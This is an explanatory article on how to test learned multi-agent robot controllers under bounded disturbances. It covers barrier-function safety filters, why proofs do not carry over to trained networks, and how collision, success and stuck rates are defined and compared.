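# Testing the safety of learned multi-agent controllers under bounded disturbances

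## What is tested, and why testing is needed

A learned multi-agent controller is a neural network, alone or combined with an optimisation program, that turns the observations of each robot in a team into commands for its motors. Researchers build such controllers for drone swarms, warehouse robots, self-driving cars and robot arms that share a workspace. Each robot has to reach its destination without hitting the others, even when wind, imprecise actuators, delays or an unpredictable neighbour pushes it off course. Control engineers call these influences disturbances, meaning inputs that the controller does not choose.

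For some hand-designed controllers, engineers can prove that no disturbance within a stated limit will cause a collision. Learned multi-agent controllers rarely have such a proof. Their developers instead simulate the team from many starting positions and count the collisions.

### The system under test

A common model describes the team at discrete time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), d(t))

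The joint state x lists the position and velocity of every agent (robot) in the team. The vector u collects the agents' commands, d collects the disturbances, and f is the law of motion. The disturbance may take any value in a bounded set D. The bound may apply to each instant or to the total over a run, and this choice greatly affects the test. The unsafe set contains the joint states in which two agents overlap or an agent touches an obstacle. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) draw a circle of radius r around each agent and require the centres of any two agents to stay more than 2r apart. Each agent has a goal position. An episode is one run of the whole team, from a set of starting positions to a time limit.

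A small example makes these quantities concrete. Eight drones fly in a horizontal plane and have to swap positions. Each can accelerate at up to 1 m/s² in any direction, and wind adds up to 0.5 m/s² to each drone separately. With a time step of 0.03 seconds, drone i moves by

p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.03 v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.03 (u(t) + d(t))

where p is its position, v its velocity, u its commanded acceleration and d the push of the wind. The joint state then holds 32 numbers, four for each drone. Let every drone have a radius of 5 cm, so that a collision occurs when two centres come within 10 cm of each other, and let an episode last 60 seconds, or 2,000 steps.

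Wind pushing a drone forward at full strength halves its braking to 0.5 m/s². A drone moving at 1 m/s then needs 1 m to stop, compared with 0.5 m in still air. If two drones approach head-on at that speed and both are pushed forward this way, they need a gap of 2 m instead of 1 m to avoid each other by braking alone.

Many published models leave out the disturbance d. The equations of motion in GCBF+ contain only the state and the command, so theorems about them don't account for wind. By contrast, *Robust Multi-Agent Safety via Tube-Based Tightened Exponential Barrier Functions* (Koulong and Pakniyat, 2025) adds a bounded disturbance to each agent's command, which is where the wind enters in the eight-drone example.

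### Three kinds of learned controller

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy is a network that maps each agent's observations to its command. The designer defines a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the reward it receives. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) describes a typical case. Three small networks encode a drone's own state, its neighbours and the nearby obstacles, and the policy outputs the thrust of the drone's four rotors. Its developers trained it in a simulated room ten metres on a side, scaled it to 32 drones in simulation, and then flew it on real Crazyflie quadcopters without further training.

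Such training encodes safety in the reward, usually as a penalty for collisions. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So et al., 2025) points out that even the best policy under such a reward may collide. Suppose the penalty is 5 points for a collision and 2 points for a detour. A shortcut with a 20% risk of collision loses 1 point on average, so the best policy takes the shortcut. Researchers can instead cap the average amount of constraint violation. The most popular training method multiplies the violation by an adjustable weight. If the cap is zero, the weight can rise but never fall, because the violation is never negative, and training becomes unstable as the weight grows.

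A different family of methods, which includes GCBF+, trains the policy together with a neural control barrier function, a second network that scores how safe a state is. The score should be negative in every unsafe state, and whenever it is non-negative, some allowed command should be able to keep it from dropping below zero. Qin, Zhang and colleagues, in *Learning Safe Multi-agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, jointly trained the two networks with 8 agents and used the policy with up to 1,024.

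The remaining family builds a planner or a filter on a learned reachability value. *NeHMO* (Chen, Kingston and Qureshi, 2025) applies this to robot arms that share a workspace. For each pair of arms, it trains a network to approximate a value V that is positive exactly when one arm can still avoid a collision, even if the other makes the most harmful moves it can. The planner then searches for the motion that brings its arm closest to the goal while keeping V above a small margin at the end of each short plan. If the search fails or runs out of time, the arm executes the most evasive command that the value function implies. *LEAP-CBF* (So, Yu and Fan, 2026) instead uses as its value the smallest total disturbance that could drive the system into failure while a fixed fallback policy is in control.

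Some designs combine these components. In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) place a reachability-based filter behind a reinforcement-learning policy. In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) learn a barrier function and a reinforcement-learning policy at the same time, for systems whose dynamics are unknown.

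### Barrier functions and safety filters

Write h for the barrier function and C for the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0. Without disturbance, h is a valid barrier if for every x in C there is an allowed command u with

h(f(x, u, 0)) ≥ h(x) − γ(h(x))

Here γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0 and γ(s) ≤ s. With γ(s) = 0.1s, for instance, h may lose at most a tenth of its value in one step. A quantity that loses at most a tenth at a time never becomes negative, so a team that starts in C stays in C. If C contains no unsafe state, the team never collides. The version for continuous time replaces the difference between two steps with a rate of change: some command must keep the rate at which h changes at or above −α(h(x)), where α plays the role of γ. (Some papers reverse the sign and let h ≤ 0 mark the safe side.)

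The robust condition brings the disturbance back. For every x in C there must be one allowed command u such that

h(f(x, u, d)) ≥ h(x) − γ(h(x)) for all d in D

The order of the terms matters because the controller must choose u before it knows d, so a single command must work against every gust that the bound allows. Consider two of the eight drones on a head-on course, and let h be the gap between them minus the distance they need to brake. With a gap of 1.5 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, h is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 m in still air and 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 m under the worst wind. This state is therefore in the safe set of the barrier that assumes still air, but not in that of the barrier that accounts for the worst wind.

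A controller cannot check infinitely many possible gusts at every step. Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, replace these checks with one stricter inequality. If a state change of size s changes the barrier function h by at most L·s, and the disturbance moves the state by at most w in one step, then the controller only needs to satisfy the undisturbed condition with a margin of L·w. In the eight-drone example, the wind changes each drone's velocity by at most 0.015 m/s per step, so w is about 0.042 for the whole team. With L = 2, the required margin is about 0.085 at every step.

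A safety filter enforces such a barrier condition. Another controller, usually a simple one that steers towards the goal, proposes a command. The filter then solves a small optimisation problem to find the allowed command that satisfies the condition and is closest to the proposal. Far from danger, the proposal already satisfies the condition, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

With more than two agents, one condition per pair may not be enough. Eight drones form 28 pairs, and a command that steers a drone away from one neighbour may send it towards another. Choi and colleagues describe states in which each pair could avoid a collision on its own, but no set of commands satisfies all pairs at once. Reachability researchers call a region of such states a "leaky corner". Finding these regions without redoing the analysis for all agents together remains an open problem.

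### GCBF+: a theorem and a trained approximation

GCBF stands for graph control barrier function. The graph has a node for every agent and every detected obstacle point, and links each agent to whatever lies within its sensing radius. The same function h applies to every agent and takes that agent's neighbourhood as input. Anything at the edge of the sensing radius must have no effect on h, so that its value does not jump when a neighbour enters or leaves range.

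Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about any function h that meets this definition. Suppose that no two agents collide and none hits an obstacle whenever h ≥ 0 for every agent. Then a team that starts with h ≥ 0 for every agent, and whose commands always satisfy the barrier condition, stays safe for all time. The theorem holds for any number of agents, whereas earlier barrier theorems fixed the team size in advance, so training on 8 agents and flying 1,000 makes sense in principle.

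GCBF+ trains a barrier network and a controller network, which produces the commands in flight. It collects states by running the current policy. It labels a state safe if the team then avoids collisions for a set number of steps (32 in most of the experiments) and unsafe if a collision is already under way, and leaves other states unlabelled. The training loss adds a penalty wherever the barrier network has the wrong sign on a labelled state or violates the barrier condition on a sampled one. Training also pulls the controller's output towards the solution of an exact safety filter, because the filter itself solves for all agents' commands together and is too slow to run in flight for a large team.

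Several of the theorem's assumptions fail in practice. Even if the loss falls to zero, the barrier condition holds only at the sampled states. The policy network imitates the filter's commands and may deviate from them. The model leaves out wind. The theorem also treats time as continuous, while simulations and flight computers work in steps, and the steps alone may cause collisions. Zhang and colleagues also tested a hand-designed barrier method with its own safety proof, and it kept close to 100% of agents, but not all, free of collisions. They suspect that the time steps, which the proof ignores, caused the remaining collisions. In the eight-drone example, two drones closing at 2 m/s come 6 cm nearer in a single step, more than half the distance that defines a collision.

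The theorem guarantees that an exact barrier would prevent collisions, but the trained networks do not prevent all of them. With more than 1,000 agents, GCBF+ kept over 80% of them free of collisions. Network error probably explains part of the shortfall. Randomly drawn starts may also contribute, since in a crowded area a team can begin outside the set that the theorem covers.

### Why the proof does not carry over

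Other methods have the same gap between the theorem and the trained network. So and colleagues prove that the exact version of their value, shifted by a positive threshold, is a valid barrier, and that filters built on it withstand any disturbance whose total stays within a budget. They then approximate the value by reinforcement learning and acknowledge that the guarantees do not automatically extend to the approximation. Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, make the general point that penalising violations at sampled states does not turn a network into a certificate.

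A barrier proof requires an inequality to hold at every state in a region, so a single exception can invalidate it. If the network outputs 0.1 at a state where the true barrier value is −0.1, the filter treats the state as safe and may allow a command that leaves too little room to brake. A network that is accurate on average may still make such errors at some states.

The slope of h can also have large errors even when the errors in h are small, and a continuous-time filter uses the slope to predict how a command will change h. For example, adding 0.01·sin(1000s) to an exact barrier that depends on a distance s changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by as much as 10. Near the boundary, the filter could then approve a command that lowers the true barrier when the command should raise it.

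Checking more states helps, but the number required grows quickly. A grid with only ten values for each of the 32 numbers in the eight-drone state has 10³² points. Formal verification avoids the grid by reasoning about whole regions at once. Shakhesi and colleagues divide the state space into boxes and search each for a state that violates the condition. They add any violations they find to the training data and train again until none remain. An older approach uses a general-purpose logic solver to check the condition. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) notes that such solvers limit the size of the network and the number of state variables. It replaces the solvers with upper and lower linear bounds on the network and its slope.

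Formal verification does not yet extend to the learned controllers that fly large teams. Zhang and colleagues call it "difficult, if not impossible" for their networks. In November 2026, Bhave and Khound still listed GCBF+ among the methods whose learned certificate nobody had verified. They checked their own barrier, for one quadrotor with 12 state variables, only on samples.

Safety proofs are feasible when a designer gives up the learned network. Koulong and Pakniyat have each agent follow a planned path using a feedback law that provably keeps it inside a tube around that path, for any disturbance within a given bound. The planner then keeps the tubes apart. The smallest tube for which the proof works has a radius proportional to the disturbance bound, so doubling the maximum wind disturbance doubles the clearance needed. The designer must know the equations of motion and a true bound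 on the disturbance.

Running a test episode requires no proof about the network. The controller runs as it is, with its errors, time steps and conflicts between neighbours, and the episode shows whether a collision follows. One collision refutes a claim that the controller is always safe, but no number of episodes without a collision can prove that claim, because other starting states and gusts remain untested.

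### One test, from start to record

In one possible test of the eight drones, the tester draws eight starting points at random in a square 4 m wide, and draws again if any two lie closer than 0.5 m. All drones start at rest, and each one's goal is another drone's starting point, an arrangement that So and colleagues used with six simulated agents. The tester also fixes a rule that generates the wind, such as random gusts or a search for the most harmful push, and checks that the wind never exceeds 0.5 m/s².

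The simulation then repeats one cycle up to 2,000 times. It computes what each drone can observe, feeds this to the network and receives eight commands. It reduces any command above 1 m/s² to that limit, adds the wind and moves the drones forward by 0.03 seconds. It then measures all 28 distances between drones and records any below 10 cm.

At the end, the tester records whether each drone collided, whether it reached its goal, and when. For example, the tester might record that drones 3 and 6 came within 8 cm of each other at step 412, that drone 5 was still hovering short of its goal after 60 seconds, and that the other five arrived safely. A careful tester also saves the starting points and the wind in order to test a second controller under the same conditions.

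Zhang and colleagues ran a similar exercise with up to eight real Crazyflie drones, which weigh about 30 grams each. The drones started in a circle, and each swapped places with the one opposite. The team repeated the flight 32 times with six drones and had no collisions.

Test results depend on chance in both training and evaluation. Training starts from random network weights and draws random data, and a number called the training seed fixes both. Each seed yields a different controller, even when the code and settings are identical. During evaluation, the controller stays the same while the starting points, goals and wind vary from episode to episode. Zhang and colleagues trained three controllers for each simulated task and ran each on 32 sets of starts and goals, which makes 96 episodes but only three training runs. Some papers use "seed" differently, as when So and colleagues report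 200 seeds per configuration and mean evaluation runs. If two controllers finish all 32 episodes cleanly and the third has collisions in six, the average collision rate of about 6% describes none of them. More episodes would measure each controller's collision rate more precisely, but only more training runs could show how often the method produces a controller like the third.

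## Counting collisions and constraint violations

A tester needs a rule for identifying collisions from the positions a simulator records. Under the usual rule, from GCBF+, two agents of radius r collide when their centres are 2r or less apart. Zhang and colleagues set r to 0.05 in all their simulations, so two agents collide when their centres are 0.1 or less apart. An agent hits an obstacle when some point of the obstacle lies within r of the agent's centre.

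A constraint function expresses the same rule through its sign. For agents i and j, take

g(i,j) = |p(i) − p(j)|² − (2r)²

This is positive while the circles are apart and negative when they overlap. A constraint violation is a state in which a constraint function is negative. (Circles that just touch collide under the first rule and violate nothing under the second, but computed distances almost never land exactly on 2r.)

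Unlike the barrier function h from the previous section, g does not account for the distance that agents need to brake. In the head-on example with a gap of 1.5 m, h is −0.5 m in the worst wind, while g is well above zero. A tester who counts states with negative h counts dangerous approaches, some of which end without contact. A violation rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states which function was used.

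What counts as a collision also depends on the chosen distance. Qin and colleagues use the diagonal of an agent's bounding box as the minimum distance between centres. Two identical boxes farther apart than this cannot touch at any orientation, but two square robots one metre wide can break the rule while passing side by side with a 20 cm gap. *Neural Flocking* (Roy, Mehmood and colleagues, 2019) models agents as points without bodies, so a "collision" there means that two agents come closer than a chosen spacing of 2 units, not that they make physical contact.

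### Margins, time steps and the aftermath of a collision

Designers often use a larger collision threshold in training than in testing. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dashing for the Golden Snitch*, trained small teams of racing drones by reinforcement learning. With three drones, the training penalty for a collision applied at distances up to 0.48 m, including a safety margin of 0.16 m. The simulated tests used a threshold of 0.2 m. A pass at 0.3 m would therefore have incurred a penalty in training but not counted as a collision in the tests. The margin is sensible, but collision rates from two papers are comparable only if their thresholds are in the same proportion to robot size.

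Simulators also check distances only at discrete time steps, so they can miss collisions. When two of the eight drones close at 2 m/s, they move 6 cm relative to each other between checks. If they fly straight through each other, they stay within the 10 cm collision threshold for 20 cm of relative travel, and at least three checks detect the collision. If they are 9.8 cm apart at their closest, they stay within the threshold for only 4 cm, and a third of such passes fall between two checks. A tester who saves only every fifth step has 30 cm between checks and also misses a third of the collisions in which the drones fly straight through each other.

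The problem is worse for racing drones. In real flights, two of Wang and colleagues' drones reached a relative speed of 26 m/s. At that speed, the drones move 26 cm relative to each other between checks made at the control frequency of 100 per second. With a 20 cm collision threshold, those checks would miss about half of all passes with a closest distance of 19 cm. Their simulator runs at 1,000 steps per second, and checking at every step would cut the movement between checks to 2.6 cm and catch all of these passes.

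A tester can also compute the closest approach between checks. Let q be the relative position of two agents at the start of a step of length Δ, and w their relative velocity. The distance is smallest at time

s = −(q · w) / |w|², limited to the range from 0 to Δ

and equals |q + s·w|. In the eight-drone model, velocity stays constant within a step, so this formula is exact.

What happens after a collision differs between simulators. In GCBF+, the agents keep moving and can pass through each other. *LEARN* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains palm-sized drones to cross obstacle fields and simulates a bounce during training. Both drones reverse direction, lose 20% to 80% of their speed and go into a random spin. A bounce can push a drone into a third one, so a single mistake may produce several collisions. In other simulators, the first collision ends the episode. If the contact between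 drones 3 and 6 at step 412 had ended the eight-drone episode, the other six would count as collision-free after only a fifth of the flight time.

Ending episodes early can also bias the sample if the simulator starts a new episode as soon as the old one ends, as many do. Suppose half of all starts lead to a collision after 5 seconds and the other half to a safe arrival after 20. A tester who runs many copies for 20.8 seconds and counts every finished episode finds a collision rate of 65% instead of 50%, because copies that crash early have time to crash again but not to arrive safely. *TASC* (2026), on a service robot that drives through crowds, avoids this error by counting only the first episode in each of 10,000 parallel simulations.

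### Rates per time step, per agent and per episode

Let c(i,t,k) be 1 if agent i is in collision at step t of episode k, and 0 otherwise. With N agents, T steps and K episodes, the three main collision rates are

per time step: (1/KNT) · sum over k, i and t of c(i,t,k)

per agent: (1/KN) · sum over k and i of [max over t of c(i,t,k)]

per episode: (1/K) · sum over k of [max over i and t of c(i,t,k)]

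The maximum over t is 1 if agent i collides at any time, even briefly. Each safety rate is 1 minus the corresponding collision rate.

Some papers count at most one collision or near-collision per step for the whole team. *Neural Flocking* divides the number of states with a collision by the total number of states. *One Ocean, Many Tasks* (2026), a benchmark for marine robots, uses a near-collision ratio that counts one near-collision per step even if several pairs are close.

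In the eight-drone episode, let drones 3 and 6 stay within 10 cm of each other for ten steps, and let nobody else collide. The same contact then yields four collision rates:

| Unit | In collision | Total | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drone at one time step | 20 | 16,000 | 0.125% |
| The team at one time step | 10 | 2,000 | 0.5% |
| One drone | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| One episode | 1 | 1 | 100% |

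The rate per episode is always at least as high as the rate per agent, which is always at least as high as the rate per time step, because a maximum is never smaller than an average. Reporting only the rate per time step (the top row) therefore makes a controller look safest.

Researchers also count collision events. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026), an overlap counts as one collision however long it lasts, but an overlap between two robots counts twice, once for each robot. By that rule, the contact between drones 3 and 6 counts as two collisions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) uses "collision rate" for the number of impacts per vehicle per run, which is not a proportion because it can be 2 or 3.

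A total also depends on how much the robots do. A robot can reduce its collisions simply by delivering fewer parts, so the factory paper relates the total C to the number of parts P that the robots collect and deliver, using the score 1/(1 + C/P). Ten collisions give a score of 0.9 over 90 parts and 0.5 over 10 parts. *Zero-Shot MARL Benchmark in the Cyber-Physical Mobility Lab* (2026), a benchmark for small automated cars, reports collisions per 100 m of combined travel.

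### The per-step safety rate and the objection to it

Early work on learned barrier functions for large teams used the most lenient unit for counting violations. In 2021, Qin and colleagues defined the safety rate as the share of safe states, averaged over all agents and time steps, and tested with ten trials. An agent could enter the dangerous set many times in one trial, and each entry lowered the rate only in proportion to how long the agent stayed there.

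Yu, Yu and Gao (2022), in *Learning Control Admissibility Models with Graph Neural Networks for Multi-Agent Navigation*, adopted this metric. They trained a network to classify commands as safe or unsafe, using three agents, then tested it with up to 512 agents on 100 random cases per setting. The safety rate stayed near 100%. In a separate chasing game with 64 simulated cars, it was 99%. In a single trial, a rate of 99% could mean that one car was pressed against an obstacle for 64% of the time, or that all 64 cars were hitting something for 1% of the time each.

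In *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, which introduced GCBF, Zhang, Garg and Fan (2023) called the metric "slightly misleading" because it measures the portion of collision-free states. They directed the remark at Yu and colleagues, but it applies equally to the 2021 paper, which Fan co-wrote. The objection is sound when the aim is to find out whether a robot will survive its trip. A drone that touches another for one step out of 2,000 has a per-step safety rate of 99.95%, even though the collision may have made it crash. The share of safe states is still useful for violations that the robot can recover from, such as a lost buffer.

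The 2023 paper instead measured the share of agents that never collide during an episode, so an agent that collides once counts the same as one that collides fifty times. It averaged this share over 16 random sets of starts and goals for each of three trained policies. The later GCBF+ tests used the same definition with 32 sets and episodes of 4,096 steps. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, 15 of 100 agents collide at some point, so the safety rate is 85%.

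### What a per-agent rate implies for a whole episode

With 100 agents, a per-agent safety rate of 99% means that one agent per episode collides on average. The rate does not show how the colliding agents are spread over the episodes, so it does not imply that the team nearly always flies without a collision.

Let M be the number of agents that collide in an episode. Its average over all episodes equals the share of episodes with a collision multiplied by the average of M within those episodes:

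100 × 0.01 = 1 = (share of episodes with a collision) × (average M in those episodes)

If agents can collide only with each other, an episode with a collision involves at least 2 agents and at most 100. The share therefore lies between 1/100 and 1/2. It is 1% if one episode in a hundred ends in a pile-up of the whole team and the other 99 are clean. It is 50% if every second episode contains a single collision between two agents. For N agents with a per-agent safety rate s, the general result is

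1 − s ≤ collision rate per episode ≤ N(1 − s)/2

with an upper limit of 100%. Where agents can also hit obstacles, one agent is enough for a collision, and the upper bound doubles to N(1 − s).

Each collision involves at least two agents, so the agents' collisions are not independent. Multiplying their probabilities of avoiding a collision as if they were independent gives 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37% of episodes without a collision and 63% with one, which exceeds the maximum of 50%. The result is too high because the calculation assigns a probability of 37% to episodes in which exactly one agent collides, which is impossible.

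Under these bounds, a team of 100 needs a per-agent safety rate of 99.98% to guarantee that at most 1% of episodes contain a collision. GCBF+ kept over 80% of more than 1,000 agents free of collisions. If the rate were exactly 80% with 1,000 agents, an average of 200 agents would collide per episode, and anywhere from 20% to 100% of episodes could contain a collision.

Experiments that report results both per drone and per run show where real controllers fall between the extremes. Chiu and colleagues flew eight simulated drones through obstacles in 50 random runs for each task. They report the share of drones that reach the goal without a collision and the share of runs in which all eight do. A drone that never reaches the goal therefore counts as a failure even if it doesn't collide.

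| LEARN test | Success per drone | Success per run | Success per run if drones were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 drones, straight line | 97.5% | 88% | 81.7% |
| 8 drones, swapping goals | 84.3% | 48% | 25.5% |
| 24 drones, straight line | 88.2% | 16% | 4.9% |

On the straight course, 10 of 400 drone flights failed, spread over 6 of the 50 runs. When the drones swapped goals, about 63 flights failed in 26 runs. Failures cluster because a collision between two drones brings both down in the same run, and because all eight drones face the same obstacle layout. Multiplying the individual success rates therefore underestimates the team's success rate. Going from 8 to 24 drones on the straight course lowers the success rate by 9 percentage points counted per drone and 72 points counted per run, so whether the method seems to scale depends on which unit is used.

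The collision rates in LEARN also show how easily units get mixed up. For a competing planner on the straight course, the paper lists a 95% success rate per drone and a 12% rate of collisions with obstacles. If 12% of the drones had hit an obstacle, at most 88% could have succeeded. For LEARN, one table lists 2% both for collisions between drones and for collisions with obstacles, while another lists 8% and 12%, with identical success rates. The figures would be consistent if the larger ones were percentages of runs and the smaller ones percentages of drones.

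Wang and colleagues use another unit, the mean number of collisions per drone per trial, and count a trial as successful if all drones complete three laps. With three drones, the collision rate was 10.5% on one track, where 15.8% of trials failed, and 24.5% on another, where 36.8% failed. On all five tracks, the share of failed trials is almost exactly 1.5 times the collision rate. This ratio is N/2 for three drones, the upper limit of the conversion, and would be expected if nearly every failed trial had a single collision between two drones, for instance because a collision ended the trial. With five drones, a collision rate of 5.9% could account for failures in at most 14.8% of trials, but 16.2% failed, so at least a few must have failed for another reason.

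### What a yes-or-no count leaves out

With a 10 cm threshold, a collision count scores a pass at 10.1 cm as perfect and one at 9.9 cm as a failure. It also counts a brush between two drones the same as a head-on crash. Three further measurements recover much of the lost information.

The smallest separation in an episode is the minimum distance between any two agents at any time step. It is useful even when there are no collisions. In the factory tests, the physical robots were not supposed to collide, so the researchers compared the minimum and mean distances between them instead. Wang and colleagues report that two real drones on a head-on course kept at least 0.35 m apart, and readers can judge the remaining margin far better from that figure than from "no collision". If wind reduces the smallest separation of the eight drones from 40 cm to 15 cm, the collision rate stays at zero even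 though most of the spare distance is gone.

Averaging the smallest distance in each episode over all episodes can hide a near-collision. *CoCoNav* (2026), on robots moving among pedestrians, reports this average alongside the collision rate per episode. If the smallest distance is 1 m in nine episodes and 5 cm in a tenth, the average is 90.5 cm. The lowest value, or the value that 5% of episodes fall below, would reveal the 5 cm episode.

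The depth of a violation is the amount by which the distance falls short of the required one:

depth = max(required distance − actual distance, 0)

Roy and colleagues use this expression as a penalty in the optimiser that generates their training data. In the eight-drone episode, drones 3 and 6 came within 8 cm of each other, which is a depth of 2 cm. Depth matters most for buffers, because it distinguishes a harmless shallow intrusion from a near crash. For solid bodies, depth depends on how the simulator handles contact, since simulated agents that pass through each other can reach depths that real ones cannot. Neither depth nor separation measures impact speed, so testers have to log it separately.

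Time in violation is the number of steps, or the share of an episode, during which a constraint function is negative. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) reports the share of time steps in which a robot intrudes on the positions that people are about to occupy. The paper also averages the robot's distance from people, but only over those steps. A robot that makes one deep intrusion can therefore score worse than one that constantly makes slight intrusions, so the average should be read alongside the time share. The benchmark for small automated cars measures distance traveled instead of time, so a car that spends 40 m of every 100 m outside its lane scores 40.

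Counting the states in which a collision occurs measures how much time a controller spends in collision, not how many runs include one. *Neural Flocking* reports 311 collisions with obstacles for one learned controller, or 0.93% of all states in 100 test runs. These figures fit runs of 334 states each, so all 311 could have come from a single run, or every run could have had about three.

Several thresholds together give a coarse scale of severity. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) penalises both the loss of standard separation between aircraft and near mid-air collisions during training, with a critical horizontal distance of 0.2 km for the latter. Choi and colleagues divide the space around a robot into three layers. A collision is imminent with a neighbour in the innermost layer, several neighbours in the middle layer may become dangerous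 to deal with at once, and robots in the outer layer are of little concern. A tester could count how often a robot has two or more neighbours in the middle layer to detect crowding before it causes a collision.

### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Will the whole team finish without a collision? | Collision rate per episode, with team size and duration |
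| Will a given robot get through its trip? | Collision rate per agent |
| How much of the time do robots intrude on a buffer? | Violation rate per time step |
| Is a busy controller more dangerous than a slow one? | Collision events per 100 m or per completed task |
| How much room was left in a test without collisions? | Lowest values of the smallest separation |
| How serious were the violations? | Depth, duration and speed of impact |

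The collision rate per episode is the relevant measure for an operator who would have to stop the whole team after any crash. It stops distinguishing controllers in very large teams, where nearly every episode may contain a collision. A controller that loses 5 agents in 1,000 and one that loses 200 can both have a collision rate of 100% per episode, and only the rate per agent shows the difference.

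Testers can choose the collision threshold and the unit for the rates after the simulation if they save the distance between every pair of drones at each step. The eight drones form 28 pairs, so an episode of 2,000 steps produces 56,000 distances. Any rates computed from them cover only the instants the simulator saved.

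## Reaching the goal, and getting stuck

A controller that holds each of the eight drones at its starting point would bring every collision rate from the previous section to zero. The drones start at least 0.5 m apart, and each can accelerate twice as hard as the worst wind can push it, so it can stay close to its starting point in any gust. But the controller would be useless, because no drone would reach its goal.

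A test therefore has to count arrivals as well as collisions. Fan, Long and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Distributed Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained mobile robots to steer directly from laser scans. They define the success rate as the share of robots that reach their goals within a time limit without any collision. A robot can fail by hitting something or by running out of time, and the two failures call for opposite remedies. Testers can't tell from a low success rate alone whether robots are colliding or running out of time, so they need a separate stuck rate, the share of agents or episodes that neither collide nor reach the goal before the time limit.

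### When the three rates add up to 100%

Each agent either reaches its goal in time or does not, and either collides at some point or does not. This gives four possible outcomes:

| | No collision | At least one collision |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | Success | Arrival after a collision |
| Does not reach the goal in time | Stuck | Collision without arrival |

The collision rate covers both outcomes in the right-hand column. The success, collision and stuck rates therefore add up to 100% if the success rate excludes arrivals after a collision, the stuck rate excludes agents that have collided, and all three use the same unit.

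In the eight-drone episode from the first section, five drones arrived, two collided and one was left hovering. The success rate is 62.5%, the collision rate 25% and the stuck rate 12.5% when each drone is counted separately. If the episode is counted as a single outcome, the collision rate is 100% and the other two are zero, so the rates omit the hovering drone's failure.

Success and collision rates can add up to more than 100% when success includes arrivals after a collision. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, trained a single simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not observe. The simulated pillars are not solid, so the arm can pass through one and still reach its goal. With the thickest pillars, policies trained without a safety-margin reward reached the goal in about 99% of episodes and collided in 90.4%.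 They reached the goal without a collision in 9.5% of episodes.

Readers can sometimes calculate a range for the collision-free success rate. If a paper reports that a share A of agents arrive, with or without a collision, and a share c collide, the collision-free success rate is between A − c and the smaller of A and 1 − c. For example, if 90% arrive and 10% collide, it is between 80% and 90%.

Mixed units cause a different problem. In *MRNAV*, Şenbaşlar, Luiz and colleagues (2023) flew eight simulated quadrotors for 300 seconds and gave each a new goal whenever it reached the last one. Their deadlock rate counts robots, but their collision and completion rates count trips to a goal. In a maze without moving obstacles, one version of their system ended with all eight robots deadlocked, no collisions and a completion rate of 4 out of 4, because the total leaves out the trips that the deadlocked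 robots never finished. The full system completed 151 out of 151 trips in the same maze with no deadlocks. Both versions have a completion rate of 100% and a collision rate of zero, so a reader needs the deadlock rate or the number of trips to tell them apart.

### Four working definitions of stuck

The simplest rule uses only the time limit. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) sent four to eight simulated robots through a doorway or a corridor from both sides at once. A run timed out if any robot had not reached its goal after 1,000 steps. A policy trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in at most 48% of runs in any setting. When the researchers added a program that detects standstills and plans an order of passage, at least 95% of runs succeeded. They report only success rates, so the failures could be standstills,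 collisions or both. They also state 100 runs per setting, but rates such as 15.63% cannot come from 100 runs, though five successes in 32 runs would give that figure.

A second rule adds a speed threshold. *Topology-Guided ORCA* (Cheraghi Pouria, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines an agent as stuck if it has not reached its goal by the end of the episode and its speed is below a third of the average. In tests of ORCA, a widely used hand-designed rule for avoiding collisions, with ten agents among obstacles, 2.85% of the agents got stuck by this definition. On 14% of the paths, however, an agent froze for at least 30 consecutive frames out of the 196 in an episode. If the average comes from the same episode, the rule also misses cases where the whole team crawls at the same low speed, because no agent is below a third of the average.

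A third rule detects a mutual standstill. In *Distributed Multi-agent Navigation Based on Reciprocal Collision Avoidance* (Dergachev and Yakovlev, 2021), each agent computes its average speed over the last 250 time steps. If this is below 1% of the top speed, the agent requests its neighbours' average speeds. It declares a deadlock if at least one of them is also below this threshold, since two neighbours that both stop are probably blocking each other.

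The fourth rule measures progress instead of speed. The detector of Wang, Luo and colleagues raises an alarm if a robot does not advance to the next waypoint on its route within a set time. It also raises alarms for a mutual standstill and for two robots that are each other's most imminent collision risk. The last alarm is useful for calling in help early, but it would be a poor basis for a stuck rate because it can also flag two robots that are about to pass each other at full speed.

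### Hard cases

The four rules give different results in common cases. For the eight drones, "slow" means an average speed below 5 cm/s over 5 seconds, and "no progress" means that a drone away from its goal has gone 10 seconds without getting closer to it than its previous closest distance. A mutual standstill also requires a slow neighbour.

| What the drone does | Time limit | Slow | Mutual standstill | No progress |
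|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hovers for 12 s to let others pass, then arrives | Not stuck | Stuck | Stuck if a neighbour also hovers | Stuck |
| Circles at 0.5 m/s until time runs out | Stuck | Not stuck | Not stuck | Stuck |
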